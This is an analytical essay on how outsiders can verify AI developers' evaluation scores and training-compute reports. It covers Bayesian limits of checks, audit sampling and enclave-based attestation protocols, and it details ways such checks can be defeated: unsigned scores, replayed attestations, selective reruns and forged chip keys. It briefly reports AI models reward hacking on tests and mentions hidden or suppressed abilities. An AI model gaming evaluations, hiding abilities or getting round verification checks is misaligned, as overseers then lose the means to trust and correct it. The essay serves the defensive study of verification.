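# Verifying AI evaluation results and compute reports when the check is less reliable than the claim

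## What developers report and how much a fallible check can add

In AI governance, verification means finding out whether what a company reports about its AI systems is true. Of the figures reported by the companies that build the most capable systems (developers, below), test scores and training compute matter most to outsiders. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and lists its results on tests of, for instance, mathematics, programming or breaking into computers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Regulators use it as a rough, early sign of what the model may be able to do.

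An evaluation score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules used to run the test, so changing the harness may change the score substantially. A compute figure is commonly calculated by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours they ran and their utilisation (the share of peak speed that the work achieved), so a 20% error in any one of these produces a 20% error in the total. Developers also have reasons to want some figures to be high and others low. A high mathematics score helps sell the product, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay its release, and a high compute figure may bring legal duties.

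Outsiders can rarely repeat the test or the training, so they have to rely on checks that may be wrong, partial or under the developer's influence. Such a check still adds some evidence, up to a limit that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Who checks, and what each side keeps back

A verifier is any outside party that checks the developer's report, such as an auditor, an evaluator, a regulator, a customer or a foreign government. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that users, insurers, investors and policymakers are affected by systems they have little means of examining. They add that most outside assessments still rely on published information and public products. Published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result.

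According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the start-up Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself and keeps control over the conclusions. Its test of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring without doing the task, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% over 25 scenarios and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. An independent verifier like Gray Swan can test any model it has access to, but it can't tell from such a test whether a run that the developer reported took place or how much compute went into the model.

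Developers invite other verifiers in. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's list of what they may have access to, depending on what each evaluation needs: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the staff responsible.

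Checking would be simpler if the developer published the model, the test and the logs, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why neither side wants that. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced commercial systems, and whoever copies them has the model. Their theft is also a national security concern. Architecture and training methods are trade secrets with fairly direct cash value. By one estimate, algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a competitor who learns the methods can avoid the expense. Training data may contain personal information or material that invites a copyright claim. A description of the safeguards helps people who want to get round them.

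The verifier also has secrets to protect, chiefly the test questions. A model that has trained on the questions can score well without having the ability, and if the test runs through the developer's own servers, the developer can record every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set of problems from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and never on the fully held-out set. Questions about cyber-attacks may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each party needs something that the other wants to keep private, and they find that existing arrangements for outside evaluation do little to protect the verifier's secrets.

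Company records raise the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation and governance records in the non-public material that auditors need, but a developer would understandably hesitate to share a table of how many chips each project had, because it also shows what the company intends to build. The evidence therefore reaches the verifier through a verification channel, which here means the route and everyone and everything able to alter the evidence on the way.

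### Four claims inside one number

Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 12% on a set of computer-intrusion tasks, and a reader concludes that the product on sale would not help an intruder much. The reader has accepted four separate claims. The table lists them, with their counterparts for a compute figure.

| Claim | Test score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the reported run took place as described | The model attempted these tasks under this harness and solved 12% | The training run used these chips for these hours and performed this many operations |
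| Identity: the model tested is the model in use | Customers reach the same weights, settings and safeguards | This run, and no other, produced the model in service |
| Completeness: nothing relevant was left out | No run with a more alarming score went unreported | No further training, on other chips or at another site, is missing from the total |
| Meaning: the result supports the inference | 12% on these tasks says something about intrusion outside the test | The total says something about the model's abilities or its legal status |

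Each can fail while the others hold. A developer could run the test as described and then sell a different version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues see a standing incentive to do so, because the version most useful to customers may not be the one that does best in an audit, and a company that can swap versions can look good in both settings. A developer could also report one honest run and omit nine others. Or it could report all its results for the right model, but use a test whose tasks don't resemble anything a real intruder does.

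Occurrence and identity are about correctness, meaning whether what the developer reported is true, while completeness is about whether the developer reported everything it should have. A method that is excellent for checking correctness can be worthless for checking completeness, and a technical check usually applies to only one row of the table. For example, a cryptographic proof that a run took place gives the reader no information about unreported runs. The reader's conclusion requires all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

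### What one check does to the odds

Take one claim, say occurrence, and one check, which the claim either passes or fails. Odds are the convenient unit: a claim with probability p has odds of p to 1 − p in its favour, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of a pass:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability that a true claim passes, divided by the probability that a false claim passes. The denominator is the false-accept rate, e. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1/e, however expensive or sophisticated the check is.

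With even odds beforehand and a false-accept rate e of 5%, a pass raises the odds that the claim is true to at most 20 to 1, or 95.2%. Reaching 99.9% requires odds of 999 to 1, and so a false-accept rate of about 0.1% or less. If one true claim in ten fails the check for an innocent reason, such as a missing file or a software mismatch, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.05 = 18, and a failure no longer proves the claim false. Starting from even odds, a claim that fails still has about a 9.5% chance of being true.

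With a 5% false-accept rate, a passed claim is about 95% likely to be true only if it was as likely to be true as false before the check. If the verifier gave the claim only a 10% chance beforehand, perhaps because the reported compute seems far too low for the results, a pass at e = 5% raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a 69% chance. The chance is lower because most claims checked in this situation are false, and 5% of those still pass.

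This allows an exact meaning for the statement that a check is weaker than the claim. Let q be the confidence that the developer asserts, or that the reader needs for whatever decision hangs on the report, and let p be the prior probability. The check is weaker than the claim if, even when it passes, the odds stay below q to 1 − q. For a check that every true claim passes, that happens whenever

e > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

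From even odds with q = 99.9%, the threshold is 1/999, the 0.1% already given. From a 10% prior, it falls to about 0.011%. Whether a check is too weak therefore depends on the claim and the prior as well as the check itself. The same re-run of a test might be ample for a score that nobody had reason to doubt but far too weak for a surprising one.

### When the developer controls the channel

So far, e has covered the check's own errors. Cryptography can make some of them negligible, and explaining how requires five terms.

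A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or program that changes if the content changes. A developer that gives a verifier the hash of its weights commits itself to those weights without revealing them. An ordinary version label doesn't do this, because anyone can put the same label on different weights. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs there. An attestation is a statement of which software the enclave loaded, signed by the hardware with a key it holds. The root of trust is the key or party that a chain of checks relies on without checking it, often the chipmaker's key. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the attestation to be reliable.

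Suppose, then, that nobody can forge the signature, and e is effectively zero. The multiplier 1/e would be unlimited. But the developer may own the building, the machine and the network cable, and employ the people who operate them. Let c be the chance that it controls the channel well enough to get a false claim through regardless: it has extracted the key, or it feeds the genuine enclave a doctored input. A false claim can now pass in two ways. With probability c the developer pushes it through. With probability 1 − c the channel is sound and the claim slips past the check by ordinary error. The effective false-accept rate is

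c + (1 − c)e

With c = 2%, even an unforgeable signature multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at most 50. This raises a 50% prior to at most 98.0% and a 10% prior to at most about 85%. The next table gives other combinations, assuming that true claims always pass.

| e, error of the check | c, control of the channel | Odds multiplied by | From a 50% prior | From a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
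| 5% | 0 | 20 | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 14.5 | 93.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47.7 | 97.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 (unforgeable signature) | 2% | 50 | 98.0% | 84.7% |

Once e is well below c, reducing it further adds little. Replacing a check that errs once in a thousand times with a perfect one raises the multiplier only from 47.7 to 50. The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence. If a laboratory reports a false match once in a thousand comparisons, a match to a profile that only one person in a billion shares multiplies the odds by only about 1,000. Repeating a check does not remove the ceiling either. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled police line-ups in which 1% are biased against the suspect, and found that no number of unanimous witnesses could raise a 50% prior probability of guilt to 95%.

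The 2% is only an illustration. No laboratory can measure c the way it can measure a re-run's error rate, because c depends on the developer's skill, opportunities and motives. It is also a rate among false claims, and a developer has more reason to interfere when its claim is false. A long record of honest reports that passed the check is therefore poor evidence that c is small.

Outsiders can examine the terms on which developers share evidence with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which will spend four months inside OpenAI, has accepted that the company may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. Transluce may have access only to models, safety documents and researchers that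 OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, though the terms for Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement.) METR received about 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic and interviewed employees there for a study of how fast the company's models are improving. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, but METR still published its main finding, that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled.

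Such terms don't prove that c is large. A developer can withhold a document without forging one, and some of the restrictions protect secrets that any sensible company would protect. The restrictions mainly reduce completeness, because a developer that chooses the witnesses and the documents can hide an awkward fact without lying. More access helps only to the extent that it lowers e or c for a particular claim, which fits the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

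### Sampling a log, and what is not in it

Reports often rest on many records: thousands of test answers, or the saved steps of a long training run. A verifier with a limited budget will re-check some of them at random. If a fraction f of the entries is false, each draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

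1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, a verifier must draw 299 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.1% are false, it must draw 2,995. Checking 299 entries therefore tests the claim that fewer than 1% are false with a false-accept rate of just under 5%, and a clean sample multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 20 at most. As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs about 3/f draws, where f is the fraction of false entries it wants to catch. The length of the log hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample.

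Financial auditors use the same reasoning. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control and finds none in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, the formula gives a 95.4% chance of finding at least one departure in 60 items.

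The calculation depends on conditions that an interested party can break. The verifier must draw the entries itself, from the whole log, and the developer must fix the log before learning which entries will be drawn, for example by handing over a hash of it in advance. Each re-check must also recognise a false entry. If it does so only half the time, f becomes f/2 in the formula, and the probability that 299 draws succeed at a 1% rate falls from 95% to 78%.

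Random sampling is also poorly suited to finding a single false entry. If the only false entry in a log of 10,000 is the headline score, a random sample of 299 entries has a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires sampling 9,500. Under the PCAOB sampling standard, auditors examine individually any item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as one that could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. The equivalent for AI is to re-run the headline result every time and sample the rest.

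Increasing n cannot reveal a run that the developer never logged, even if the verifier re-checks every entry in the log. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, separates two assertions for this reason. "Existence or occurrence" covers whether recorded transactions took place, and "completeness" covers whether the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. Under the sampling standard, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from another source in which the omitted items would appear. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor starts from shipping documents and checks them against the books.

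So finding omissions requires a second body of evidence that the omitted activity unavoidably creates. Large-scale training creates such evidence because it requires chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. An unreported test run is harder to detect because it may leave no trace outside the developer's own computers. The equivalent of the shipping document would then be another record the developer controls.

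### The auditors' model of risk

Auditing also has a standard way to set how reliable a check must be, based on how likely the accounts are to be misstated. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, and it divides that risk into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will neither prevent nor catch a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures will miss an existing misstatement. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but has little power over them, so when they are higher, the auditor must do more or better work to lower detection risk.

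The appendix to the sampling standard expresses this as a product and splits detection risk in two:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk the auditor will accept, IR is the inherent risk and CR is the control risk. AP is the chance that broad comparisons of the figures and other relevant tests miss the error, and TD is the chance that detailed tests of individual items also miss it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%. If the company's controls would stop half of material errors and the broad comparisons would miss 30% of the rest, the detailed tests can miss up to 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, of the errors that remain. If the auditor can't rely on the controls or the comparisons, the detailed tests can miss no more than 5%.

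In the terms used above, inherent and control risk together correspond to 1 − p, the prior probability that the claim is false, and detection risk corresponds to e. Their product is the probability, calculated before the result is known, that a misstatement exists and goes undetected. Someone reading a favourable report wants to know how likely a misstatement is given that the check has passed, which can be a very different number. With a 10% prior probability that the claim is true and e = 5%, the product is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, which meets a 5% limit, yet 31% of the claims that pass are false, as the 69% in the table implies. Auditors of ordinary company accounts can accept this because most accounts are broadly right to begin with. No one has established whether the same is true of most contested claims about AI systems.

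The auditors' model treats the company's controls as a separate barrier, and good controls allow the auditor to test less. But an AI developer's controls over its test logs belong to the party that gains from the score, so a verifier that has not examined them should probably set control risk at 100% and rely entirely on its own tests to detect errors. The evidence standard similarly requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. Questions to company staff are not sufficient evidence on their own. The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Likewise, another thousand entries from a log that the developer can rewrite do not change c.

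The sampling standard uses the term nonsampling risk for failures that no sample size can prevent, such as choosing the wrong procedure for the purpose or overlooking an error in plain view. Its appendix assumes this risk is negligible in the product formula because of the audit firm's quality controls. A verifier cannot start from that assumption when its evidence comes from a machine that the developer owns and operates.

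## Running an evaluation inside attested hardware

In principle, an enclave solves the mutual privacy problem for both sides, even when an interested party operates the machine. The operator should also be unable to swap the model or edit the score.

*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private testing, compared having a third party everyone trusts run the test with running it in an enclave, where the hardware replaces the third party. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues developed the enclave approach into a full protocol, built a prototype and measured its speed and cost.

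### From boot to signed score

The protocol assumes a developer that will not release its weights, an auditor that will show its test only to a regulator, and a rented machine that neither the developer nor the auditor trusts. Before the run, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test, which consists of a dataset and the code that gives the questions to the model and scores its answers.

1. The machine boots an enclave from a public software image. The hardware hashes the components as they load and stores the results in registers, so the final values depend on exactly which software loaded.
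2. The software in the enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the register values and the public key. Anyone can compare the values with those of the published image and check the signature against the hardware vendor's key.
3. The developer uses the public key to agree on an encryption key with the enclave, encrypts its weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test. The machine's operator carries both uploads and can read neither.
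4. The enclave decrypts the model and the test and runs them in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops malicious code in either of them from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The test code puts out a single aggregate result, R.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs an attestation that ties these hashes to R.
6. The enclave sends R and the attestation to a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can consult, and shuts down.
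7. Later, a customer connects to a second enclave. Its software downloads the attestations from the log, takes in the developer's weights and stops if their hash differs from the logged one. Every answer then reaches the customer with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

The attestation in step 2 has to include the enclave's public key because the operator controls the network. Otherwise the operator could show the developer a valid attestation from a real enclave, substitute its own key for the enclave's, and decrypt the weights when they arrived.

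Step 7 deals with the identity claim, that the model tested is the model in use. A customer of an ordinary service gets no signature to confirm this and can only test the service's answers.

The protection extends only to the items under the signature. In the main text of *Attestable Audits*, the attestation in step 5 covers the model, the test and the result. The pseudocode in the appendix signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes R beside them. A programmer who followed the pseudocode to the letter would leave the score unsigned, and anyone between the enclave and the log could change 12% to 2% without invalidating a signature. The remedy is to sign a hash of everything together:

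H(model, test, R, nonce)

The nonce, a random number that the verifier has just supplied, stops the operator from presenting an old attestation as a new one. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of their description and note that a real implementation would need it.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a binding of this kind. The signed statement covered the hash of an outcome, a fresh nonce and a measurement standing in for the model. The checking program accepted the genuine statement, flagged a changed model measurement and an old statement replayed under a new nonce, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a valid statement. Sokolov used a software emulation of a security chip and a placeholder instead of a real model file, so the experiment supports the logic of the binding but did not test the security of real hardware.

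The protocol also has an optional preparatory run, because some enclaves are too small for a full model. A first enclave quantises the full model M, storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement that the smaller model came from M. The auditor tests the smaller model, and the developer may serve M to customers with the smaller model's score attached. The signatures prove that the smaller model derives from M, but whether the two behave alike has to be tested. In side experiments, Schnabl and colleagues found only small differences between 4-bit and 8-bit versions: 56.2% against 57.5% on a knowledge test (counting readable answers only) and 2.4% against 2.2% toxic answers. Those are averages on public benchmarks. If quantisation removed a rarer and more dangerous ability, the attached score would make the full model look safer than it is.

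### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits per weight, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the same model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

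| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 against $0.12). They give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected four-core machine ($2.61) with GPU inference. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that machine.

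Little of this overhead comes from the protection itself. On four cores, the enclave ran about 10% slower than the unprotected version. The price doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference comes from the lack of a GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test that requires a million tokens of output takes more than six days, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. The prototype was therefore suitable for short questions but too slow for long tasks in which a model uses tools. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

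The gap in accuracy, 51.4% against 58.9%, may be smaller than it looks. The running text gives two figures for the GPU version, 54.6% and 58.9%, and gives 57.4% for the enclave version when unreadable answers are excluded. If the 58.9% figure also excludes them, the like-for-like gap is between 1.5 and 3.2 points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once), rather than to the enclave.

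The scores from the three runs of the 4-bit model differ by up to four points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's choice of words. In any case, with 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points. An attestation can show that 51.4% is the authentic result of a run, but the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could still easily be 48% or 55%.

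### The double-blind pilot

The first trial with an actual developer and a government body took place in 2024, a year before that prototype. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a set-up designed to keep each side's material secret from the other. Anthropic supplied the model, the institute supplied code and biology questions, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. Once the model and the questions were in the enclave, the run took less than two hours. But neither side risked a real secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was GPT-2 and the test was a five-row sample of a dataset named CAMEL-bio. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of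 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes both as public assets. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but not whether either would trust the enclave with something valuable.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides did. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not release. AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute to which Brundage belongs, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they were designed to elicit help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and violent crime, among other things. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave ran on a machine in Google's cloud and combined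 an Intel processor that encrypts its memory with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

Trask and colleagues had to protect secret code as well as secret data. Two parties can safely share an enclave if both have read all the software in it, but a developer may not want to show how its model runs, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores. The researchers propose letting each party black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only elementary operations from a published allow-list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data anywhere, so the hidden code cannot leak the other party's secrets. OpenMined's software checks the blacked-out passages against the list, each party reviews what remains visible, and the enclave runs the job only after both approve. The party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other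 privileges.

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only operations from open libraries was too large a job for the project, so some of Google's code ran without inspection or allow-listing. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The uninspected code processed the decrypted prompts. An attestation can identify such code but can't show what it does with the prompts, so preventing a leak depended on the surrounding software.

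That software had its own weakness, because its build was not reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file, and so the same hash. Otherwise, outsiders can tell from the hash only that some fixed piece of software is running, not which one. Google publishes the source and expected hashes of the operating system that ran inside the enclave, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes in private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can repeat it independently. A matching hash therefore shows that the enclave runs the image Google released, but outsiders must trust Google and the validators that the image came from the published source.

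The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, so an evaluator that accepts Google's verification must trust Google too. Trask and colleagues instead recommend that every participant check the chip maker's signature itself, without depending on a central service.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) tell the public in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google cannot see them if its uninspected code, its builds and its verification service all work as they should.

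The pilot does less to help a reader verify a score than its name suggests. Trask and colleagues publish no score and describe no hash of the weights that a customer could compare with the Gemini service, so the pilot does not show that the model tested is the one customers use. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff judged them, which suggests that the grading happened outside the enclave, where no attestation covers it. The pilot's achievement was getting a major developer and two outside evaluators to put confidential material into the same machine. Trask and colleagues report that the main obstacle was legal agreements and code review rather than computing power.

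### When the cloud operator owns the model

The security argument for enclaves depends on dividing power between the cloud operator and the chip maker. According to Trask and colleagues, cheating is still possible, but the two would have to collude to do it. A hospital that rents a machine to analyse patient records can comfortably assume they won't, because both companies have a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain from the hospital's data.

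In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and its own model was under test, so it could benefit from seeing the questions or from having a safer model take the test. The chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, were separate companies, so the assumption still offers some protection. If an evaluator checked Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself and admitted only software that it could inspect and rebuild, Google would need an accomplice to cheat. But each of the disclosed gaps lets Google act alone. It could issue a false verdict from its own verification service, or leak prompts through code that it wrote, without Intel's help.

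Even with the same encryption, an attestation is much stronger evidence if the operator can't cheat without the chip maker's help. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator with a false claim would try to cheat with probability 10%, and that a chip maker would help with probability 1%. If the operator needs the chip maker and the two decisions are independent, c in the formula for control of the channel is 0.1%, and an otherwise perfect attestation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by up to 1,000. If the operator can act alone, c is 10% and the multiplier is at most 10. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true rises to as much as 99.9% in the first case and 90.9% in the second.

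A related problem with Amazon's enclaves is that AWS both supplies the secure hardware and operates the machines, so the two parties that were supposed to watch each other are the same company. Schnabl and colleagues had to trust AWS as the hardware vendor, which was tolerable for a prototype because Amazon had no stake in the Llama score. They suggest running the audit on several vendors' enclaves, though a single compromised enclave could then leak the weights or the test.

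### Looking inside the model without taking it away

Both projects tested a model by its answers. Such tests cannot reliably detect abilities that a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, or dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this limitation. An evaluator needs the model's internal computations to look for these things, but developers refuse access because internal data can reveal trade secrets.

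The design adds two layers on top of an enclave. The first is a standard interface that lets the evaluator request signals from inside the model without receiving the weights. The second is a controlled exit that limits how much information leaves.

The enclave must limit what it releases, because an evaluator with enough exact readings from inside a model could calculate its weights. For example, a layer might multiply a list of 4,096 numbers by a table of about 16.8 million weights to produce another 4,096 numbers. An evaluator who could read the layer's inputs and outputs exactly would need only 4,096 independent pairs to solve for every weight, and a model produces that many while reading a few pages of text. Summaries, rounded values and caps on the number of requests reduce the leakage, but they also reduce what the evaluator can find out. An enclave helps because the release rules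 can be part of the attested software, so the developer can check them before uploading the weights, and the evaluator can check that the signals come from the agreed computation.

The design offers three ways of dividing trust between the parties, to attract as many developers as possible. Its designers consider the underlying enclave technology ready for production, but the evaluation interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports agreement among researchers that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have deployed.

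In a smaller trial, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, worked with the think tank Pour Demain on an evaluation that recorded a model's internal activity and altered it during the run. By Tinfoil's account, the recording added at most a few percentage points of overhead. "Eager mode", in which software sends operations to the GPU one at a time instead of as a prepared batch, made the workload sensitive to the enclave. Tinfoil suggests using that mode only for the layers under observation, but has left this for future work.

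The overhead of an enclave depends on the kind of test. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5% for the type of machine in the double-blind pilot, but they cite that figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and report no measurement of their own. An evaluator planning to study a model's internals should not rely on it to estimate overhead.

### What an attestation proves

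Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain in detail what the signature means on AMD's widely used enclave technology. When a machine builds the enclave, a security processor on the chip goes through the initial memory page by page and updates a running hash:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value includes the previous one, so changing a single byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final digest. The chip then signs a report containing the digest, the chip's firmware version and 64 bytes that the software in the enclave can set to any value. The table lists what Asad and colleagues conclude from a valid report.

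| The report proves that | The report does not prove that |
|---|---|
| genuine AMD hardware with the protection active produced it | no information leaks through side channels such as timing |
| the chip had a particular version of its firmware | the machine behaves properly outside the enclave |
| the enclave started from one exact set of bytes | the code is correct or secure |
| the software in the enclave supplied particular data for signing | nobody has compromised the enclave since it started |
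| a particular key holder authorised the launch, if the owner used that option | the code does what its supplier claims |

The digest covers only the enclave's initial state, not files it opens later, code it downloads, or changes made while it runs. A model's weights are usually loaded later because they are too large for the boot image. For the signature to cover them, software in the digest must hash the weights and place the result in the 64 bytes. Sokolov points out that not every deployment does this. A service can therefore advertise a valid attestation that identifies its operating system but not its model. A verifier should ask which field of the report contains the model's hash and which program in the digest put it there.

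Even a complete attestation identifies the code without showing that it is correct. If the scoring program marks wrong answers as right, the enclave will still run it and the chip will sign the result. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes the same distinction for an AI system that helps to assess research proposals. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed a given input and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not whether the assessment was good. Bicakci's design also records a hash of each applicant's original file next to a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model reads, because the cleaning takes place outside the enclave. An evaluator that filters or reformats its questions before uploading them needs the same pair of hashes, or an outsider cannot tell whether the model was given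 the test that the evaluator describes.

An enclave also does not guarantee that a run will produce a result. The operator can stop it at any time, and AMD's design includes no protection against this. An operator that sees each result before it reaches the log can let good ones through and block bad ones without compromising the enclave. Repeated runs of the same 4-bit model scored from 48.6% to 52.6%, so a developer could gain a few points by rerunning the test, and every published attestation would be genuine. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so their protocol does not address this. If the test is private, no run can start until the evaluator uploads the questions, so the evaluator can publicly register each launch beforehand and treat a missing result as a failed test. With a public benchmark, the developer can also act as the evaluator,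 and nobody outside will know how many runs there were.

According to Asad and colleagues, the verifier should keep its own trusted copy of AMD's root key, check the list of revoked certificates, reject firmware older than a set version, and confirm that the 64 bytes contain the expected hash or nonce. It must compute the expected digest in advance, which again requires reproducible software. Skipping any of these checks raises the false-accept rate, however strong the signature is.

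The root of trust has also failed in practice. Researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which signing keys are derived on an earlier generation of AMD server chips, and could then forge reports. A patch closes the original vulnerability, but a forger can put any firmware version in a report, so requiring a minimum version does not exclude forgeries. When the stakes are high, a verifier would do better to refuse all reports from that generation.

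### When the developer holds the machine

Asad and colleagues report that people with physical access to running machines have defeated the guarantees of current enclaves. They also report that AMD tracks such attacks in its security bulletins but excludes invasive physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model. Schnabl and colleagues say their protocol resists physical attackers because the hardware encrypts all memory. At least for AMD's enclaves, they claim more protection than the technology offers.

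The exclusion makes sense for cloud computing. Asad and colleagues observe that a cloud customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable because invasive attacks require specialised equipment and possession of the running machine, and a cloud company caught attacking its customers' data would ruin its business.

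If the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, the developer whose claim is being checked has physical possession of the machine. It employs skilled engineers and can work on the hardware in private for as long as it likes. Its task is also easier than that of a data thief, who has to attack the machine holding a particular customer's data at the right time. To produce a false attestation, the developer needs the signing key of only one genuine chip, which it could extract from a spare machine months before the audit.

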